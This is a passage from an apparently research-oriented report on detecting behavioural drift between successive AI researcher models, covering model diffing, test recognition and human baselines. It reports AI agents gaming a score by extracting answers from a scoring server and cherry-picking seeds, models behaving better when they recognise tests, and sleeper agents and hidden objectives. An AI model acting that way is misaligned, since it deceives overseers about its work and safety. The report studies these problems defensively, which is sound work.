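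A more basic problem is that good changes also raise the index. If an answer doubles in length, the length feature records the maximum difference, whether the new text is padding or a caveat the original answer needed. The index can also stay low when a model breaks rules. On the truthfulness tasks, Sahoo and colleagues counted 170 violations of explicit rules, more than half of them fabrications, while the average index stayed well below the threshold. The index is more useful for deciding which answers people should read than for deciding whether a model is sound. Comparing against a fixed starting point is still right for detecting slow drift.

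### Finding out what a comparison can miss

If a comparison finds no change, the developer needs to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, worked this out for two small open models by deliberately causing drift. The method begins with a null test, in which the same model answers the same questions twice. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needed, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points.

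Kaplan then trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Comparing these with a copy trained only on correct answers separated the effect of the harmful content from the effect of extra training. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the method could reliably detect shifts of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the good answer, and of 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. Halving the smallest detectable shift would take four times as many questions.

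AI researchers usually reason at length before they answer, and this can hide changes made by training. When three quarters of the medical answers were harmful, Qwen3.5-9B gave the good answer to the self-interest questions only 1.2 points less often than the reference copy, which is within the noise. With its reasoning switched off, the same model gave the good answer 30.4 points less often. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to keep most of the change from training out of its answers. Whether this also happens in large models is unknown. To be safe, a developer should compare the old and new researchers both with and without reasoning, and record the setting as part of the harness (the prompts, tools, settings and scoring code of the test).

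Kaplan also found that one unchanged model's score varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers. That is a good reason to keep the old model as well as its scores, and to run both the old and new models on the same machine.

### Searching for changes nobody thought to test

These tests can find only the changes that somebody thought to look for. In 2023 Quintin Pope and two collaborators described a broader search in an agenda called "Supervising AIs Improving AIs". They expected AIs to choose and write training data for their successors, so that a mild bias could grow over many rounds. They proposed collecting text from a model before and after further training, using software to group similar passages, and having another AI label the groups. If 90% of the passages in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the later model, the training might have made it more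 favourable to geese. They already knew of several weaknesses, including that the groups often formed around trivial quirks of phrasing and that one group could contain both praise and criticism of the same thing.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, made a similar approach work with newer models. An AI describes how two models' answers to the same prompt differ, software groups the descriptions, and the AI turns each group into a hypothesis, which the team then checks on new prompts. They compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes Google had not documented, such as a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. This method needs only text, so it would work on the stored answers of a model that no longer exists.

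The method also misses whatever doesn't show in the text. One model that Kempf and colleagues examined had been trained to assume its user was a woman. The method never found this, because the assumption hardly ever appeared in the model's answers to their 1,000 prompts.

### Comparing the insides of two models

Model diffing usually means looking inside the networks as well. The name comes from the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. According to *Model Diffing*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, Anthropic's interpretability team popularised the term with the idea of reviewing a new model's safety by looking at how it differs from one already in use. Early methods compared a model with a further-trained copy of itself. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes how one such method isolated the internal features behind "sleeper agents",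 models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. But a developer's next AI researcher may have a different architecture, in which case its internal numbers won't correspond to the old one's.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), published in March, presents a tool for that case. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the technical details. It works in five steps:

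1. Both models read the same text, half of it from the web and half from chats. The researchers record 100 million matching pairs of activations from the middle layers.
2. They train a third network, a crosscoder, to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction in the network's activity that often corresponds to a concept.
3. They divide the dictionary into a shared section and a section for each model. Features from one model's own section can't help to describe the other model.
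4. An AI labels the features by looking at the text that activates them, and the researchers pick out labels that sound worrying.
5. They amplify or suppress each chosen feature while the model runs, which is known as steering. If the behaviour changes as the label predicts, the feature probably controls it.

The third step is the new one. Apart from an auxiliary term, training minimises the sum of two errors:

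‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖²

Here x_A and x_B are the real activations of models A and B, x̂_A is a reconstruction from A's own features and the shared ones, and x̂_B is the same for B. In an ordinary crosscoder, a feature that helps with both models reduces both errors, so training favours shared features and tends to obscure what is unique to one model. Separate sections remove that bias but produce more false alarms, as Jiralerspong and Bricken found on artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

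The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. In Qwen they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it produced propaganda. The DeepSeek model had a similar feature. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. GPT-OSS-20B had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers described only this last behaviour as unexpected. Earlier work had led them to look for the political differences.

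The tool found the Communist Party feature in all five runs, which differed in their random starting point or in the size of the model-only sections. It found the American exceptionalism feature in four of the five, and narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's status, in only two or three. A single run can therefore miss a real difference, and it also produces thousands of candidates, most of which don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic describes the tool as a way to screen for differences that people then have to investigate. If AI agents investigate them instead, the developer is again relying on AI judgment.

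In preliminary tests, the tool also struggled to compare closely related models, such as a base model and its further-trained version, and a new AI researcher may be a further-trained version of the frozen one. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes how earlier crosscoders produced features that appeared unique to a chat model but weren't, although a different training method fixed much of this. Drift may also involve no new features. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Galichin and colleagues in which further training mostly changed how strongly a model used features it already had. If a new AI researcher gave less weight to weak controls in an experiment, the relevant feature could be in the shared section, where a search for features unique to one model would miss it.

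### Later tools and frontier models

Anthropic had not applied the tool to frontier models by the time it was published. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic had already used another form of model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to follow how signs that the model recognised tests emerged during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, lists uses of model diffing that range from tracking how concepts form in early training to finding what a language model gains when it learns to process images.

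Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that writes its own prompts, compares two models' answers and tests its guesses about how they differ. The team ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and found that 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference. But it missed the same hidden assumption about the user's gender that Kempf and colleagues had missed. The team attributes this to the test model's training, which had also made its answers shorter and plainer, so the agent found those differences first. A real successor would also differ from its predecessor in many obvious ways, so the agent could miss hidden changes there too.

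*Diff Mining* (August 2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token, collects the tokens whose scores differ most, and ranks them by how often they appear. Even on unrelated text, small shifts in these scores can point to what a model was trained to do, and the method found a hidden objective in some hard cases where an earlier method failed. To use it, an archive would have to keep the old model able to run, because the stored text of old answers doesn't contain these scores.

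### Greater ability also changes behaviour

A more capable researcher should differ from a less capable one. If the new model rejects an experiment that the old one accepted, it may have detected a flaw that the old one missed, or it may have become unreasonably strict. The comparison records the same disagreement in either case. Google DeepMind's agent found changes for the better and for the worse between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. The newer model was much better at writing to an exact word count, but it also repeatedly named the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne".

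Comparing what research agents do instead of what they write has the same problem. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that summarises agents' actions and looks for kinds of action that one model takes more often than others. This can expose cheating, because stronger models have gamed tests in ways that weaker ones never tried. But many of the distinctive patterns are legitimate strategies, and people have to decide which ones are cheating.

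Training that doesn't worsen a model's behavior can also shift measurements inside the network. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct medical advice moved Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking without making the model behave any worse. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. Kaplan could tell the two apart only because the experiment included a matched reference copy. A developer could make a similar comparison for the last stages of training by training a second successor without the suspect data, but could hardly afford to do this for a whole frontier model. In most cases, the developer will know how far the new researcher has moved but will need other evidence to decide whether the move was an improvement.

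### A capable model may recognise the test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Kaplan cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests. This is dangerous because if only the new researcher behaves better when tested, it will look closer to the old one than it is, or even better than the old one. Archived questions could make this worse, since a test from 2025 may mention models and methods that nobody uses in 2028, and a capable model could easily tell that the question isn't real work.

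According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Kaplan also describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat in training. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made it look aligned on chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Such a model can behave better in tests than in real work without deliberately recognising the tests, if the tests resemble its safety training and the work doesn't.

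Two AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. But drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, so models recognizing the test probably didn't distort the results much. The experiment used small models with no evident reason to hide anything, so it is weak evidence about a capable model that conceals its drift on purpose.

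The best defence against a model recognising the test is to use real work. A developer could take tasks at random from the new researcher's ordinary workload, give the same tasks and tools to the old one, and compare the results without telling either model. This works only for tasks the old model can attempt, and there will be fewer of these as the work gets harder. A second defence is to measure a model's activations, which it may not control even if it controls its answers. Kaplan recommends both defences but tested neither against deliberate concealment.

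## Human researchers' results as a yardstick for AI researchers

An old and a new AI researcher may share mistakes, so it is useful to compare their results with those of people who worked on the same problem. Anthropic published two comparisons of AI agents with human researchers in 2026, and the agents did better in both. But the people worked under such different conditions that the human scores are weak evidence of what human researchers could have achieved.

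### April 2026: a weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of that problem, with a weak model in place of the people. Researchers train a strong model on the weak model's answers, many of which are wrong, and try to get the strong model to outperform the weak one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6.

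The teacher and the student were two small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and Qwen3-4B-Base. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chat replies. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the student trained with the teacher's help, and C is the student's accuracy when it trains on the correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers. If W were 60% and C were 80%, a student with 64.6% accuracy would have a PGR of 0.23, and one with 79.4% would have a PGR of 0.97.

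Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues had given each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools. Without these directions the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

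The agents also tried to game the score. On a mathematics version of the task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding version, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained many copies with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others extracted the correct answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction for a single test item and checking whether the PGR went up. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours.

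Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But even an agent that followed the rules could look at its test score before deciding what to try next, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting that particular test. Results on new data are more informative. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

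Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of reading the model's own preferences was too crude. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account, it had scored only 0.78 on the original task. If the technical account is right, the 0.97 method has no reported production test. Later readers will need the code and logs to settle which account is correct.

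### August 2026: ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten ways models misbehave, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to design training methods for small open models. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

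Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline here is the untrained model's score. A method's overall result was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore have scored zero, although the ordinary average is 40%. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

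The human baseline came from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each chose the failure they were most confident of fixing and was paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds.

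On all seven failures, the agents beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. This average includes failures on which every human idea scored zero, so the agents passed the humans with their first working method. On the four failures where a human idea earned a valid score above zero, the average was 8.6 hours. Five agents worked at once, so 8.6 elapsed hours could mean up to 43 hours of agent work.

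For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20% on average. These figures compare the agents' best method with the average human idea. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal somewhere between 60% and just over 70%, depending on how one reads the "20%". The best of the six researchers was therefore much closer to the agents than to the average of the other five.

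### What the human scores measured

In April, the two human researchers tuned four known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the humans' code. The figure of 0.23 measures how well those four methods work after a week of tuning. Nobody knows what the researchers would have achieved if they had spent the week on their own ideas. They also had less time. If both worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800.

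In August, the people did contribute their own ideas, but they never saw a result. An agent whose method scored zero could find out which benchmark had failed and try again, while a researcher whose idea scored zero because of a badly chosen learning rate had no second attempt. Chen and colleagues print the best human idea for deception in full. The proposal describes its settings as "starting values to tune" and includes a fallback in case training harmed the model's abilities, so its author clearly expected to adjust it.

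That idea also had the same core as the agents' best method for deception. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, and they differed mainly in their refinements. So on deception, the comparison mostly measures how much repeated testing adds to an idea that people also had. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the paper, calls the human ideas "one-shot". Chen and colleagues say in both versions that they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

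The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, whereas there were only about four human ideas per failure. If all methods were equally good and random noise moved each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 scores would be about 8 points above the true value, on average, and the best of four about 3 points. The agents would then lead by about 5 points through luck alone. Luck can't explain all of the agents' results, because their methods also outperformed the untrained models on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. But the top scores seem to overstate the agents' progress. In a separate behavioural audit for deception, where lower is better, the winning method scored 5.7, slightly worse than the 5.4 scored by a method from the middle of the ranking.

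The human researchers could use AI assistants to find papers and write up their proposals, provided the concept was their own. A second expert then reviewed each proposal and could correct it. The proposals are therefore reasonable evidence of which methods people thought of, but poor evidence of how people search the literature or explain their reasoning.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have done better. Another of their experiments roughly compares the agents with a professional effort. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to design training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, and its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Sonnet 5 scored lower even though it was optimising for this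 audit and Anthropic's normal training was not limited to the ten failures. The released model's result isn't a human baseline, though, since Claude already does much of Anthropic's work.

### What these baselines could still be used for in 2031

The April result should remain useful for checking whether the test still works. Wen and colleagues published their code, datasets and baseline methods, and both models are open, so someone in 2031 could rerun the four methods that the human researchers tuned. If the best again scored close to 0.23, the test would probably be working as it did in 2026, and a new agent's score could be compared with the 2026 scores. But an agent can hardly improve on 0.97, so the test won't show which of two later agents is better. Later agents' training data may also include descriptions of the winning methods.

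The 30 ideas from August record what experienced researchers thought worth trying in 2026, before they saw what the agents came up with. If AI researchers in 2031 never consider an approach that people often proposed in 2026, the aims of the research may have drifted, or somebody may have found a good reason to drop the approach. The agents in the study already searched narrowly. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas to start from. This made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 methods.

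Thirty ideas are too few to support much of this. People proposed seven for jailbreaks, six for deception, 17 for five other failures combined, and none for the remaining three. An approach may be missing from a set of three or four ideas by chance. Someone could also improve the old baseline later by giving each idea the rounds of testing its author never had. A tuned version would show how good the idea was, but whoever tuned it in 2031 would almost certainly use AI.

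Both studies used crisp problems, where the score already shows whether a method worked. A human baseline matters more for fuzzy judgments, such as whether an experiment has adequate controls, which result deserves a follow-up, or how much ten similar papers add to the case that a model is safe. Neither study recorded how people make these judgments.

Recording human researchers' results is expensive because people have to do whole research projects. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each turned one research idea into a finished experiment. Nineteen worked on human ideas for an average of 113 hours, and 24 worked on AI-generated ideas for an average of 94. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. Together, the experiments took about 4,400 hours, which would cost around $660,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid in August.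 By comparison, 30 ideas at eight hours each would cost at most $36,000.

### What to record so that others can reuse a baseline

A human score is of little use later if nobody knows how people achieved it. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022), Cowley, Natter and colleagues pointed out that machine learning lacked an agreed way to measure human performance for comparison with algorithms. Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025, and McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew on it the same year for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard they developed with 23 experts from government, companies and research. STREAM covers tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but its rules on human baselines would suit alignment research equally well.

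*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on frontier models from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable gaps in the reports. STREAM aims only to help readers interpret a score at the time of publication, whereas an archive should let somebody repeat the test years later with other people or another AI. That requires the items below, only some of which STREAM covers.

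- **Participants.** Under STREAM, a report must give their number and qualifications, and for full credit it must explain how the developer recruited them. The word "expert" alone is too vague. McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' advice to calculate in advance how many people a study needs. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of six people has a standard error of about 8 points. It takes 64 people to bring that down to 2.5.
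- **Time.** The record should include both the time limit and the time people actually spent. "Up to eight hours" could mean two.
- **Tools.** STREAM requires a list of the resources that people could use. If these included AI, an archive should also keep the name and version of each model, what people used it for, and the full conversations. Otherwise nobody will be able to separate the human contribution from the AI's.
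- **Pay and other incentives.** Careless participants make people look less able than they are. STREAM's model text describes a base rate of $200 an hour with bonuses for high scores. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, participants could keep their projects and develop them into papers, which may have motivated them more than the money.
- **Instructions.** An archive needs the exact wording, the worked examples and the rules, together with whatever the AI received instead. Developers often shorten or adapt a test for people, and STREAM requires them to disclose any important difference.
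- **Failures.** Of the 66 people who began the execution task in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 23 never finished. Chen and colleagues' reviewers could reject a proposal and give the slot to somebody else. An archive should keep whatever such people produced. As Wen and colleagues point out, human researchers usually publish only what worked, while agents record every dead end by default. Without the human failures, a later reader would be comparing people's best work with everything the AI tried.
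- **Raw work.** This means notes, code, drafts and individual scores, not just averages. Graders' standards change, so later graders need the original work in order to mark it again. Participants should agree to this reuse at the start, because it may be impossible to find them ten years later.

It is also worth keeping part of the collection unpublished to test AI systems that have never seen it.

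### Why work done without AI is getting harder to collect

The best evidence that such work is getting scarcer comes from software development. In a study from early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers choose their own tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) announced in February that the larger study's results had become unreliable, mainly because more and more developers didn't want to work without AI.

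Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours but a person 20 hours. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

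Holding back tasks distorts a human baseline as well as an estimate of how much AI helps. In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, five take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI, and the other five take five hours each either way. All ten together take 125 hours by hand and 35 with AI. If the developer holds back the first five, the remaining tasks take 25 hours either way, and AI appears to save no time. The average time per task by hand also falls from 12.5 hours to 5. An archive built from these records would make people seem faster without AI than they are, and it would have no examples of people doing the long tasks.

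METR believes that cutting its pay from $150 to $50 an hour discouraged some developers, but it attributes most of the change to their higher expectations of AI. Researchers can therefore still pay people to work without AI, but the price is likely to rise as AI improves. People who rarely work without AI may also get out of practice. A baseline from 2028 might then show how well people work without a tool they depend on, rather than how well they worked before they had it. METR didn't measure this loss of practice. It also didn't study alignment researchers, though they write a lot of code and have access to the same tools.

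The term "human baseline" is coming to include the work of people who use AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people online and paid them £15 an hour to answer questions. They could search the web and use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. That rule makes sense for studying how people work in 2026, but it makes the results a poor reference for judging AI, since some of the answers may have come from a model. Participants spent only about three minutes on each question, which left little time to check an AI's answers. Banning AI isn't simple, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results.

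METR is considering several new designs, two of which would suit an archive. One would give everybody the same fixed tasks, so people couldn't hold back the ones they dread. Later AI systems could then attempt those tasks too. The other would run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. METR also mentions assigning each person to work either always or never with AI, but it expects even more people would refuse to take part.

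Short experiments would suit the judgments that the Anthropic studies left out. A researcher who wouldn't give up AI for a month might give it up for two days to read accounts of experiments and write down which conclusions the evidence supports and what to test next. The researcher would have to record these judgments before seeing any AI's opinion. Hiring 28 researchers for two eight-hour days at $150 an hour would cost $67,200, less than four times what Anthropic spent on its nine agents in April.

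## Unpublished and held-out human research as a test

A rediscovery test hides an existing human finding, gives an AI what the researchers knew beforehand, and checks whether the AI reaches the same answer or a better one. Unlike the contests between human and AI researchers, it doesn't require people to do new research each time. It can also cover questions that have no built-in score. To look for drift, a developer would run the same tests on a frozen AI researcher and each of its successors. If the frozen model reaches most of the hidden findings and a later one doesn't, the developer has a specific change to investigate.

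The test means little if the AI already has the answer, and AI models are trained on much of what people have published. So either the finding must never have been public, or someone must control what text the model is given.

### Proposals for alignment research

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests using unpublished research, such as work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), two nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI. An AI could try to reproduce the findings or improve on them. Greenblatt thinks this research plausibly resembles the hardest-to-check work that people might hand to AI.

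Much of this work is conceptual, so no experiment can settle disagreements about it. If an AI disagrees with an old MIRI memo, either could be wrong, and the people judging the dispute may have the same blind spots as whoever wrote it. Greenblatt treats closeness to a human answer as a convenient but flawed proxy. The best answer may differ from the best human guess, and a developer who optimises an AI to match human guesses may eventually make it worse.

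Greenblatt therefore also proposes testing AIs in fields where people can better check the answers, such as string theory. The developer would remove the field's later results from the training data and watch how the AI progresses from an early, confused state. If filtering is too hard, the developer could train a new model from scratch, either on another model's outputs (distillation) or only on text from before a very early date. Greenblatt expects these analogous fields to allow the most thorough tests, but the tests would be laborious to set up and would reveal less about whether an AI makes good strategic decisions.

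Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* suggests holding out alignment research from 2020 to 2025 and seeing how much of it AI agents can discover. More broadly, developers could hold out all training data from after 2020 and check whether agents make superhuman forecasts and find the key results of major fields. These tests are meant to show whether agents can do research that people can't grade, but developers could also use the held-out material with archived models to compare one generation of agents with the next.

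One commenter objected that strictly limiting an AI's knowledge would probably cripple it for many kinds of research, but that without strict limits it could tell original research from work that people know how to grade. In alignment, much of the work from 2020 to 2025 consists of experiments on language models, so an agent also needs models from those years to experiment on. A chat model from 2024 was trained on the alignment papers of 2022, and the agent could ask it about them. The developer would therefore have to filter those models' training data as well as the agent's.

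### Training models on text from before a date

Telling a current model to behave as if it were 2020 would be easier, but according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model playing an investor in 1928 might never mention the coming crash but still advise against buying shares. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, cites an argument by Underwood and colleagues that fine-tuning doesn't remove such anachronisms either.

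Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on dated text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which does this with Polish text from before 1918, describes two model families built so that forecasts can't draw on text from after a model's cutoff. TiMaGPT consists of twelve small English models with cutoff years from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT has yearly checkpoints from 1999 to 2024. Ranke-4B, which has four billion weights, goes back further, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens and wrote a test of 2,344 historical events, partly to check it for knowledge of anything after its cutoff.

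The best-documented example is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). The team wants to find out whether such models can arrive at later inventions. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

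Talkie is far from that. The team showed its models a few Python programs, which no text from 1930 contains, and asked them to write new ones. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best of these, the model was given a function that shifted each letter forward by five places, and it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus.

Talkie also shows how hard it is to enforce a cutoff. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter the training text for anachronistic phrases, but the model still reproduces some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a document is misdated or an old book has a modern introduction. Modern transcription software also sometimes inserts recent facts into scanned pages. Training the chat version added more modern influence, because the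 team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers. After that process, an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists.

A model with a 2020 cutoff would have more and better text to learn from than talkie, by a wide margin in quantity. But nobody seems to have trained a model with a deliberately early cutoff that is anywhere near capable enough for alignment research, and training one would cost about as much as training any other frontier model. Archived models are a partial substitute because each already has a cutoff. GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024, so a developer could test it on alignment findings from 2025, provided the model has no web access.

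Two other designs don't need a cutoff. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes deleting a result, and the knowledge that would reveal it, from a trained model, then asking the model to derive the result again from basic axioms or tools. A proof checker or a hidden set of software tests would verify the answer. This suits clearly defined results, but current deletion methods often leave traces of what was deleted. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests artificial worlds with newly invented, hidden laws, so the answer can't be in any training data. In alignment research, the nearest equivalent would be to train a model with a hidden flaw and ask the AI researcher to find it.

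### How well models have done

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test to what an archive would need. Agents were given the research question, datasets and evaluation criteria from each of 30 papers on how language models behave, all from leading machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. They had to design the experiment, run it and write a conclusion. In one task, they had to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

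An AI grader split each conclusion into separate claims and compared them with those in the paper. Precision P is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall R is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100. These runs date mostly from August 2025, so current agents would probably do much better. The pattern of failures is more useful than the score. Agents did well when the procedure was obvious and badly when the finding depended on a control. One paper on racial bias in medicine first removed every hint of race from patients' notes and then added back a single label. All the agents skipped the first step, and two scored zero. An archive should detect falling standards such as weak controls, so it should include tasks like this one.

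Scores also varied a lot between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. With this much variation, a single run per item would be almost useless for detecting drift.

Some agents might have remembered the papers. Wang and colleagues compared tasks of similar difficulty from before and after each model's cutoff and found no consistent advantage for the older papers, but the groups were tiny. With the same mix of easy, medium and hard tasks in both periods, GPT-5 averages about 41 on papers from before its cutoff and 35 on later ones. That gap could easily be chance, but the data can't rule out a modest benefit from memory.

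Wang and colleagues also checked whether agents lost points for valid conclusions that differed from the paper's. Only 4.5% to 10.9% of the unmatched claims were plausible alternatives, and most of the others contradicted the paper or were irrelevant to the question. For agents of that period, a mismatch was usually a mistake. But the share of plausible alternatives was highest for the two best agents, and as AI researchers overtake people, more of their mismatches should be improvements.

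In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested how well models come up with research ideas, the step before the experiment. They gave models the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that a paper cited and asked for five guesses at the paper's main idea. Across 643 papers from machine learning and five natural sciences, the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the real idea with 13.3% of its guesses. A system in which four models criticised each other's guesses and chose the best through a tournament reached 36.0%. On the 236 papers that appeared after every model's training cutoff, the system still reached 31.1%.

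The bibliography is a bigger hint than it seems, because the authors chose their references after they had the idea. Five papers on negation and three on lie detectors practically suggest a paper that combines the two. An archive should therefore record what researchers had read when they began, as well as the references they published. AI judges also decided what counted as a match, and nobody has yet compared their judgments with human ones.

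In a related test, an AI system only has to predict results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a system could predict if a new prompting method would beat an existing one. The researchers used 35 ideas that had never been on the internet, about half from people and half from an AI. Experts had spent an average of 103.4 hours trying out each idea. After the researchers removed ties, the system was right on 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. Getting more data takes a lot of expert time, because experts have to carry out every idea.

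It's easier to use experiments that people are running anyway. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks tests on unsolved problems above tests on held-out results, and both above rediscovering known results, provided someone records the question, the available information and the set-up before the answer exists. A laboratory could ask its frozen and current AI researchers to predict the result of each human experiment before it finishes. Nothing would need to be kept secret, because the results wouldn't exist yet. But this test will no longer be possible once people stop running their own experiments, so a laboratory that wants a record of these predictions should start now.

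### Making and spending a sealed set

Someone has to seal human findings for later tests while people are still producing them. If they publish a hash of the sealed file the same day, anyone with the file can later check that it existed by then and hasn't changed. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise an AI that saw the hash of a short finding could work out the finding by hashing thousands of likely sentences until one matched.

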